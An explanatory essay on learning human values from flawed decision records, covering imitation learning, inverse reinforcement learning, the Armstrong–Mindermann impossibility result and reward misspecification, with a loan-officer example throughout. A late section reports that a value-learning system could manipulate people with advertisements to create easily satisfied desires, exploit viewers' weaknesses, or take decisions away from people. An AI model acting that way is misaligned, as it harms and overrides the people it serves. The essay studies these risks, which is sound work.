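# Learning human values from records of flawed human decisions

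## What a record of decisions shows, and what it leaves out

Artificial intelligence and economics both have methods for learning values from past decisions. A machine receives a record of choices and the situation in which a person made each one, and works out either how to choose as that person did or what the person wanted. These methods are attractive because few people can write down their goals in a form a machine could use. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat an older example about training a robot to scramble an egg. Plenty of people can demonstrate the task, but nothing in the theory of machine learning indicates what numerical score would train the robot to do it.

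The approach has an obvious weakness. People make mistakes, the record contains them, and nothing in it marks which entries they are.

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how the school's assessors sorted written applications and wrote a program to do the same. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. By 1979 the program agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. It could also take 15 points off an applicant for having a non-European name, and it took three off women on average. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost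 an interview because of their sex or racial origin. It stressed that the program had introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already there. Franglen probably did remove some inconsistency. But the 90 to 95% agreement, which persuaded the school's administrators that the program could replace people, measured how closely it matched the panel's decisions, including the prejudiced ones.

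### Copying the choice or inferring the aim

A demonstrator is a person whose recorded decisions a machine learns from. The demonstrator's policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives an action in each situation. Imitation learning trains a machine to approximate that policy. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the machine so that its action in each recorded situation differs as little as possible from the recorded one. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that this method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally, so the record supplies the correct action. When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the machine learns to copy them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that an imitator is not in general meant to outperform its demonstrator, although some recent methods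 try to correct for poor demonstrations.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to learn "why" an expert behaves in a certain way, from imitation, which tries to learn "how". In IRL, the machine infers a reward function, which assigns a number to how much each outcome or action is worth to the demonstrator, and then looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They recognised that many reward functions fit any one policy, and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among them.

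A reward function inferred from past decisions can carry over to conditions that the record never covered. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car owners in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been very high for so long that past behaviour offered little guide to the effects of a tax cut. The economists inferred what buyers wanted from cars and then calculated how they would respond to other tax rates. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A machine that optimises for the demonstrator's aim can also, in principle, achieve it better than the demonstrator did, and this is the advantage that flawed records put at risk.

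Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's decisions using a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R (what the person wants) and returns a policy π (what the person does), so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. The record gives evidence only about π, so a researcher must assume something about p to infer R.

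### The usual assumption: random mistakes

Most researchers assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the model to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)),

where Q(s,a) is the value of the action to that person, counting both its immediate reward and the reward that the person can expect afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that one divides by the sum over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

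Suppose a bank officer is deciding on an application, and approving it is worth 2 while refusing it is worth 1. If β is zero, the officer is equally likely to approve or refuse. If β is 1, the odds of approval are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the officer wrongly refuses 27% of the time. If approval is instead worth 4, the gap in value widens from 1 to 3, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, and the error rate falls to 5%. Under this formula, mistakes become rarer as the value they lose increases. Raising β to 3 while leaving the gap at 1 gives the same 5% error rate, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one. For most purposes this ambiguity is harmless, because it doesn't change the order of preference.

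The Boltzmann formula has a theoretical justification as well as being convenient. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for a chooser who settles for good enough, coming on average within some margin ε of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula has the maximum entropy, which means roughly that it assumes the least beyond the description itself. A wider margin gives a lower β. The same formula is applied to people who compare two answers from a language model and pick one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice there also fixes β as a single number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

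A formula that describes human error with a single number for noisiness cannot represent a person who errs in the same direction every time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, drawing on extensive psychological research on framing, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) add in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the formula cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer an unknown reward from their behavior.

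### A thousand loan applications

A hypothetical loan officer decides 1,000 applications, half from younger people and half from older people. Apart from age, the files look alike, with the same incomes and debts. If the bank lent to everyone, 80% of each group would repay. The officer approves 600 applications, 400 from the older group and 200 from the younger. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the officer can't tell who is more likely to repay within each age group, so 80% of the approved borrowers in each group repay.

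| | Older | Younger | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Approved and repaid | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| Refused | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Refused, but would have repaid (absent from the record) | 80 | 240 | 320 |

An imitator trained on these files learns that an older applicant has an 80% chance of approval and a younger one a 40% chance. If it decides at random with those probabilities, it reproduces the officer's gap between the two groups. If it always takes the more likely action, it approves every older applicant and refuses every younger one, which removes the officer's inconsistency but turns the officer's bias into an absolute rule. That rule would score higher in a test against the record, because it matches 700 of the officer's 1,000 decisions, while random imitation matches about 600.

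IRL with the Boltzmann formula does no better here. Rawat and Rust show that the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in value between the choices, up to scale, so values can be inferred from the probabilities. If the value of refusing is zero and β is 1, approving an older applicant is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and approving a younger one is worth ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The formula therefore implies that the officer likes lending to older people and mildly dislikes lending to younger ones. A larger β shrinks both numbers but doesn't change their signs. A machine that maximises this reward refuses all 500 younger applicants, applying the officer's bias more thoroughly than the officer did. That is the effect here of IRL's supposed advantage, its ability to outdo the demonstrator.

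Assuming a different planner gives a different answer from the same data. Suppose a default costs the bank twice what a repaid loan earns, so that lending pays only if more than two borrowers in three repay. Suppose also that an officer cares only about this profit and judges older applicants correctly, but wrongly believes that about 63% of younger applicants would repay. With a suitable scale for the profits, this officer approves 80% of older and 40% of younger applicants, exactly as before. A machine that adopted this officer's aim and corrected the belief would lend to both groups alike. The 1,000 decisions fit both explanations equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that behaviour alone never determines how much of it to attribute to the planner and how much to the reward.

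### Where the flaws come from

Distaste and false belief are two of several ways to arrive at the officer's record, and they call for different repairs.

Some of the variation in the officer's decisions is noise. The officer approves one file and refuses an identical one for no lasting reason, and over enough files these errors cancel out. Systematic bias, such as the officer's treatment of age, pushes decisions in the same direction each time, so more data only makes it easier to copy.

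Whether an error looks like noise or bias depends partly on what the record contains. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that all three groups tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row, regardless of the merits of the case. The pattern was stronger among less experienced people and where incentives for accuracy were weaker. This error looks like noise in a record that omits the order of the cases, but a capable imitator would learn it from a record that keeps the order. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, which would make the error a false belief as well as a bias. These categories overlap, and I doubt that any way of classifying human error avoids this.

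In simple cases of false belief, a person plans sensibly from wrong facts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a diner who walks to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed. The wasted walk is still good evidence that the diner likes noodles.

A person may also have the facts right but fail to think far enough ahead. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* gives an example of paths through a maze that are not optimal under any reward function, but that a walker who looks only a few steps ahead would take. The loan officer might weigh the first year of repayments and never consider that a younger customer could bring the bank thirty more years of business.

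People can also want two things at once, like the person Evans and colleagues describe who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A machine could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. In hyperbolic discounting, one formal account of such cases, the value people place on a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones. Such a person can choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives. The formula does not determine which of the two choices expresses the person's values.

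Finally, a demonstrator may make no mistakes but pursue a different aim from the one worth learning. Suppose the officer loses part of a bonus for every default and gains nothing for a good loan. Refusing doubtful cases is then a sound plan for the officer. IRL with a flawless model of this officer would correctly recover the officer's reward function, but a bank that automated its decisions with that function would be protecting a bonus.

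### Three missing columns

A fuller record would help to separate these causes, because the loan file lacks what the officer knew. The officer may have refused the 100 older applicants by mistake, or may have noticed something in the interview that never reached the file. Rawat and Rust show that two research traditions interpret the same Boltzmann formula in these opposite ways. Economists who model such choices assume that each person chooses optimally given something the observer cannot see. The randomness then reflects what the observer doesn't know, and there may be no mistakes to correct. An early and influential form of IRL instead treats the randomness as error in the person's optimising. For a one-off decision like a loan, both interpretations give the same probabilities.

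The record also leaves out what would have happened if the officer had decided differently. It shows 480 repaid loans and 120 defaults, but no outcomes for the other 400 applicants, who never had a loan to repay. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate decision-making by people and algorithms together, points out that such data contain an outcome only for the action somebody chose. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Here the approved younger applicants repaid at the same 80% rate as the older ones, which looks like evidence against the officer, but a defender could reply that those 200 were the most creditworthy of the younger group. Statisticians have ways to estimate the missing outcomes, but each requires an assumption about the people who were turned away.

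The third gap is the reason for each choice. A refusal looks the same in the file whether it came from a bank rule, a dislike of young people or a worry about one particular job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this gap is fundamental, because people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and a bare ranking of options leaves those out. Recording where a rule came from doesn't give a reason to keep it. For example, when a committee at St George's questioned the weight that the program gave to names and birthplaces, Franglen replied, according to IEEE Spectrum, that the rules were derived from data on earlier admissions.

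### Repayment is an outcome, not yet a value

The bank could fill the second gap by lending to all of the next 1,000 applicants. It would find that about 800 repay, with the same proportion of each age group repaying. If the bank wants only repaid loans, it could then correct the officer's error about age.

Loan records show whether a borrower repaid, which anybody with access to the accounts can check. They don't contain a standard for judging whether the loan was a good one. Suppose one borrower repays in full by selling the van their business depends on, and another defaults in the fourth year, after the loan has kept a family housed for three. The bank's shareholders, the borrowers and a regulator could agree on every entry in the ledger and still rank these two loans differently. *Ground(less) Truth* describes recorded labels as indirect measurements of what decision-makers care about,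 and such measurements can be inaccurate even when no entry is missing.

The bank would need a ground-truth value signal, an independent and trusted measure of how good a decision was by the standard one wants to learn. The panel's gradings at St George's were not independent, since they were the decisions in question. Repayment is independent, and it is a ground-truth value signal for a lender that wants only repayment, but for most other purposes it is a stand-in.

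The problem is much easier when the standard is settled, as it is in professional tennis. Rawat and Rust report a study that inferred servers' beliefs about where to aim and traced their suboptimal play to distortions in those beliefs. The economists could reasonably assume that the reward was winning the game, so they could attribute departures from good play to the planner. Lending has no such agreed measure once anyone cares about more than repayment, so correcting the officer's record requires first assuming what the loans were for.

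## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The loan officer's 1,000 decisions fit a dislike of young customers and a false belief about them equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would resolve this kind of ambiguity. They assumed that the machine already knows the person's complete policy π, which covers what the person would do in every possible situation, and how the world responds to each action. The machine can therefore predict the person perfectly, and further observation would add nothing. Its remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call any such pair compatible with the policy.

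Their first theorem states that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives; then p(R) = π for every R. The officer could want profit, the ruin of the bank, or loans for people whose surnames begin with M, and for each aim, some planner yields exactly the decisions on file. The behaviour also rules out few planners, because a planner is compatible with it if at least one reward function would lead that planner to π.

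Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. It also has a form in probability theory. To find out how strongly a policy supports a reward function, an observer needs

P(π|R) = Σₚ P(π|R,p) P(p),

which is the chance of seeing the policy given the reward, added up over all planners. P(p) is how likely each planner was before anyone looked at the behaviour. Until somebody supplies it, the sum has no value and the inference cannot start.

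IRL also has an older, milder ambiguity, which is that many reward functions fit the same policy even when the planner is known. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under the Boltzmann formula, this reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly. For the officer, it is −0.22 for approving an older applicant and −1.61 for refusing one. The difference of 1.39 is exactly the value IRL inferred from the record, so that inference did little more than restate the record in another notation.

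Conventions or extra data remove most ambiguities of this milder kind. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that, under stated conditions, an observer of a competitive game who fixes the scale of the rewards can separate what the players want from how carefully they choose. Rawat and Rust report a proof that watching someone in two environments determines the reward up to a constant, if the environments respond differently enough to the same actions. These results all assume that the observer knows the planner's form. Without that knowledge, a second environment doesn't help, because the complete policy already includes the person's behaviour there.

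### Five officers with one record

Armstrong and Mindermann work with policies that contain no randomness. Their constructions can be applied to the loan officer by treating each application, together with everything else that happened that day, as a separate situation. The policy is then a list of 600 approvals and 400 refusals.

The proof uses three pairs of planner and reward function, called degenerate, that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as a description of a person. In the first, an "indifferent" planner ignores rewards and returns π, and the reward function is zero everywhere, so the officer wants nothing. In the second, a "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for what the officer actually did and 0 for anything else. This officer wanted each of the 1,000 decisions for its own sake and never made a mistake.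 In the third, an "anti-greedy" planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for what the officer did and 0 for anything else, so the officer got every decision wrong.

Another construction takes a sensible pair of planner p and reward function R and negates both. The planner −p responds to any reward function as p would to its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negated pair produces the same policy. If the record fits an officer who seeks profit but underrates younger borrowers, it also fits an officer who seeks losses but makes such large errors that the bank usually gains.

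The table shows what a machine would do if it accepted each reading and then maximised the reward. A repaid loan adds 1 to profit, a default subtracts 2, and 80% of applicants would repay.

| Reading of the officer | What the officer wants | What the machine does | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with a false belief | Profit | Approves all 1,000 | 400 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Anything, since all actions score zero | Undetermined |
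| Greedy | To do exactly what the officer did | Approves the same 600 | 240 |
| Anti-greedy | To do the opposite each time | Approves the other 400 | 160 |
| Sensible, reversed | Losses | Refuses all 1,000 | 0 |

All five officers behave identically in every situation, so observing more decisions could not favour one reading over another. Using the last column to choose between them means scoring them by profit, which assumes that the officer wanted profit.

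### How badly the machine could do

A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy, under a given reward function. Suppose a machine's policy earns a total reward of V under the reward function R, where the best policy would earn V_max and the worst V_min. Its regret is V_max − V. If the true reward function is instead −R, the worst policy becomes the best, and the regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Human behaviour never rules out either R or −R, so no policy the machine chooses can guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

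If the right decision on an application is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, a machine that approves it risks a regret of 2, while a machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever decision is right. Without any assumption about the planner, even the officer's whole record cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than the coin toss.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. In a published review for NeurIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee thought that extending the bound to human preferences had not taken much work. The referee considered the next step, about simplicity, the paper's main new contribution.

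### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Researchers can usually get around impossibility results like this one with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a scientist who picks a simple one is often right. The same preference might lead the machine to reject the absurd officers and choose the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since the program has to contain the tosses. A machine that followed Occam's razor would choose the compatible planner-reward pair with the shortest program.

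Suppose that program is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, perhaps 20 bits long, turns it into a program for the policy π. Another 30 bits might wrap π in the instruction "ignore the reward and do this" and attach a reward of zero. The indifferent officer then needs at most 10,050 bits. The bit counts are invented, but the reasoning works for any compatible pair, however well compressed. The greedy and anti-greedy officers also need few extra bits, because a program can compute their rewards by running π and checking whether an action matches. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that all three degenerate pairs lie within a fixed distance of the minimum, provided that the programming language can express these few operations briefly.

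Under the same condition, they proved that a pair and its reversal have about the same complexity, since only two minus signs distinguish them.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that a sensible reading has to contain a lot of detail about mistakes. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to state how large the effect was for each of them, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate readings need no such detail, because they treat a person as always right or always wrong.

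Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail is absent from the behaviour. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a famous puzzle about choices between gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program that labels one answer a mistake has to include somebody's view of which answer is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for reading values from behaviour without finding one.

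These arguments show that a sensible reading is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The shortest way to reproduce a person's behaviour may be to simulate what they want and how they think, mistakes included. The program for π would then contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs built from π would be slightly longer. Even a slight difference can matter, because one standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's prior weight for every extra bit, so 50 extra bits give prior odds of about a quadrillion to one against it. In the version the referees read, this step was a formal theorem that relied on an assumption. One referee objected that the assumption was strong and that the constants could be large, but found the assumption convincing after reading the reply.

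The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. A program could store the expected profit from each loan and have the planner pick the larger number, or store the expected loss and have the planner pick the smaller one. There is no general reason for either version to be shorter, yet they attribute opposite aims to the officer. So even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor cannot reliably distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

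The freedom to divide behaviour into values and errors in different ways causes a problem that a similar freedom in physics does not. A physicist could write the entire history of the universe into its starting conditions and leave the laws of nature blank, and nobody gives up on Occam's razor because of that. A physicist who only wants to predict what will happen can accept any division between laws and starting conditions that gives the right predictions. But a machine acting for the loan officer has to maximise the values and discard the errors, so the division determines what it does.

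### Other measures of simplicity, and a look inside the head

The choice of programming language matters. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. A pair's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. This gap in the mathematics offers little practical help, because the designer of the special language would already have to know the right reading of the officer.

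Changing the measure doesn't help much either. One could penalise running time as well as length, since a greedy planner is slow because it must run the whole policy once for each available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a short piece of extra code removes the delay, and the indifferent planner isn't slow to begin with. Some people have suggested to them that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs but probably admit a hybrid, such as an officer who is indifferent about older applicants and greedy about younger ones.

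Observing how a person reaches a decision does not by itself reveal what they value either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. The two rewards are exact opposites. Reading Alice's algorithm would show which one she has if its steps were labelled "estimate from cards" and "estimate from Bob's behaviour", but the steps in a brain have no such labels.

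Armstrong's later essay *Learning human preferences* develops this point by distinguishing "black-box" knowledge of what an agent does, "white-box" knowledge of its algorithm, and "structured white-box" knowledge, in which the parts of the algorithm are correctly labelled as "beliefs", "preferences" and so on. According to the essay, simplicity is a good guide for inferring an algorithm from behaviour, but not for labelling the algorithm's parts. The simplest labelling tends to reduce the beliefs and preferences to parts that only pass information along, and to call everything else the "action selector", which brings back the indifferent planner. Even a perfect brain scan would therefore leave part of the original problem unsolved.

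### Unlimited data and ordinary mind-reading

In 2015, two years before the proof, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a less formal argument for the same conclusion. He described an "easy goal inference problem", in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

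Machine learning researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but Christiano argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would do, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs a separate account of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano called this account "the main affair", because it also determines which parts of the behaviour the machine will keep. Accuracy cannot guide the search for it, since all the candidate accounts predict the same behaviour. He doubted that writing down every human imperfection would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimised for would not help, because the most likely answer is reproductive success. He thought further progress in cognitive science might well lead researchers to conclude that the question was not well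 defined.

Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks. When driving from A to B, people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right, which may be why IRL has worked well for route recommendations. He did not expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company.

Yet people infer each other's aims all day, in cities and companies as well as in cars, so it seems odd that the task should be impossible. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can infer someone's goal even when their actions fail, and that this lets us help them.

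Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too. Anyone who reads a stranger's aims correctly must be using assumptions that did not come from watching behaviour, and since people's readings often agree, they must share many of these assumptions. The assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, are about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The program that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and their co-authors wrote also makes a normative assumption, that people search a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. It can therefore interpret a failed attempt as the result of a short search.

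This seems a good answer to the charge that the theorem is irrelevant, but it also limits what the theorem implies. Nobody builds machines that choose among all possible planners by program length. Normal IRL methods fix a planner at the start and always return a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every available action some chance fits some reward. If the assumed planner is wrong, the reward returned may not be the person's own. In practice, the greater danger is that designers will choose a planner for convenience and treat the result as a finding about the person, rather than that a machine will conclude the officer wants nothing.

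Agreement between people isn't proof of accuracy either. At St George's, several assessors shared a view of what made a promising applicant.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

Economists have the longest experience of making assumptions about what behaviour does not reveal. Rawat and Rust describe several of these assumptions, two of which lead to opposite conclusions about the loan officer. The first is "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the true frequencies of events. The officer then knows that 80% of younger applicants would repay, so the lower approval rate must express a preference. The second is that the reward is known, as economists assumed in a study of tennis servers. If the officer wants only profit, the lower approval rate must come from a false belief.

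A third approach is to fix the value of one "anchor" action in every situation. With two age groups and two actions, the officer has four unknown rewards, but the record contains only two independent approval rates. Setting the value of refusal to zero for both age groups leaves two unknown rewards to fit to those two rates. Rawat and Rust warn that this step is far from harmless. If the officer finds refusing younger people unpleasant, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the record perfectly.

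In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept the impossibility result and let the analyst choose how much to assume. They divide the description of a decision-maker into a normative part, which the analyst fixes, and a descriptive part, which the analyst estimates from the data. For example, the analyst could fix profit as the officer's aim and then estimate how optimistic or flexible the officer is. They point out that the fixed part can be much weaker than an assumption of perfect rationality. They aim to understand imperfect decisions, for example by comparing how aggressively different doctors treat patients. That comparison starts from the analyst's idea of good treatment.

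Others have looked for assumptions that would cover human life in general. One is that people are close to optimal, which Rohin Shah and co-authors later tested in simulations. Another approach is to ask people which of their choices were mistakes, although Armstrong and Mindermann caution that their answers can change with the order of the questions. *Learning human preferences* proposes assumptions about how minds work, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, by a sympathetic critic, summarises a more ambitious plan. The plan starts from "partial preferences", simple judgments that A is better than B, each tied to the mental picture in which the person made it. It then sorts these by level, putting preferences about one's own preferences first, and combines them into a single scale of value.

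Nobody has shown that any such list is sufficient. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. Their examples range from the trivial (someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry) to the contentious (a person's unconscious prejudices are not part of their values). The second assumption would settle the loan officer's case if the prejudice is unconscious. Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labels in a training set, and conclude that a machine cannot learn human values without at least a few labels. They also suspect that programmers often supply these assumptions without realising it, when they "correct obvious errors" in the data.

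### When a machine takes a bias for a value

Gorman and Armstrong also built a simple simulation of what can go wrong. A recommender system chooses one of 1,000 new videos each day for a viewer. Five numbers describe how well a video suits the viewer's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five describe how well it exploits the viewer's weaknesses, with cliff-hangers for example. The chance that the viewer watches to the end is

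exp(−d² − e²),

where d is the mismatch with the viewer's preferences and e the mismatch with the viewer's weaknesses. The two mismatches affect watching in exactly the same way, but only the preferences affect how much the viewer benefits. Watching is worth 10 − 100d² to the viewer, and doing something else is worth zero.

The researchers averaged the results over 150 simulated viewers. A system that knew everything about a viewer and chose the video they were most likely to finish succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with about 46% for a system that chose the video that best suited the viewer's preferences. But the first system left viewers worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of about −2.4, while the second gave them about +3.

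The figures depend on the formulas, which assume that a cliff-hanger is worth nothing to the viewer. The high-scoring system also had a different goal from the viewer's from the start, so it didn't misread anyone's values. But an IRL system designed to serve viewers would recommend the same videos if it assumed that viewers are Boltzmann-rational, because it would infer that they get the most value from whatever they are most likely to finish. Gorman and Armstrong cite a similar finding from a field experiment, in which some users of a recommender system clicked more because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that treated those clicks as preferences would have made their search even harder.

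A more powerful system could change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that such a system may have an incentive to manipulate people even if it calculates that this conclusion is probably wrong. It can create a desire that is very easy to satisfy, and a large enough reward can make up for the low probability that the desire is genuine. A different risk arises if the system correctly infers what someone wants and that they pursue it badly, because it can then earn more reward by taking the decision away from them.

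In the video simulation, systems that began with knowledge of the viewers' weaknesses did the most harm at first, and those that began with knowledge of their preferences did the least. Over time, both learned the rest from what people watched and approached the same poor result. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a machine to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and use them to infer values. This advice is hard to combine with IRL, which needs a model of a demonstrator's mistakes to correct for them, because an accurate model of those mistakes can also be used to exploit the person.

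## How much damage a wrong model of the decision-maker does

Anyone who uses IRL has to assume a planner, and the assumption is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. A model of the demonstrator is misspecified if it differs from how the demonstrator decides. If small misspecifications always caused only small errors in the inferred reward function, researchers could expect the inferred values to improve as their models did. But better psychology may not be enough if a small misspecification can cause a large error. There are proofs that seem to support each view.

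### What a correct model leaves open

Even with a correct model of the planner, the record of decisions doesn't determine the scale of the rewards. Another ambiguity appears when decisions have later consequences. Most models give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 per year, a reward that arrives in a year counts for 90% of the same reward today.

Suppose the loan officer can lend to a new customer immediately, which is worth 1 to the officer, or open a savings account for the customer and lend a year later on better terms. The table shows three officers who want different things.

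| What the officer wants | Opening the account | Lending a year later | Value of waiting if γ = 0.9 | Value of waiting if γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only profit | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Enjoys opening accounts, dreads the later loan | 9 | −8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Hates opening accounts, loves the later loan | −9 | 12 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

If all three have a discount factor of 0.9, each values waiting at 1.8 and lending now at 1. They therefore wait equally often, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their decisions, however many were recorded.

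The second and third rows come from the first by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. One assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the potential while the account is open is 10 in the second row and −10 in the third, and it is zero otherwise. In the second row, the officer gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on opening the account and loses 10 on leaving that situation a year later. Discounted by a year, the loss is also 9, so the two cancel. Every option the officer has while the account is open loses the same 10, so the choice among them doesn't change either.

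A third ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results. If 80% of borrowers repay, an officer who values a repayment at 1 and a default at −2 gets an average of 0.4 per loan, and so does an officer who values a repayment at −0.5 and a default at 4. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the change from one set of values to the other S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next situations s′ without changing the average. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. So these ambiguities do no harm as long as the machine acts in the demonstrator's own environment and shares the demonstrator's discount factor.

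### Which errors the standard models survive

To study misspecification, Skalse and Abate call the assumed planner f and the real one g, where each is a function from reward functions to policies. The machine observes the policy g(R*), where R* represents what the person really wants, and returns some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so any remaining error arises because several reward functions can produce the same policy or because f differs from g.

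R_h can meet two standards of success. The easier one requires it to have the same best policies as R*, while the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as R*. The stricter standard matters when the machine can't carry out the best policy, for example because the bank has money for only 600 loans and must choose among second-best plans.

The optimality model, which assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally, fails even the easier standard under any misspecification. An optimal person takes only the best actions, so the machine has to treat every observed action as one of the best. The loan officer approves some applicants and refuses others in both age groups, so the machine would conclude that the officer considers approval and refusal equally good.

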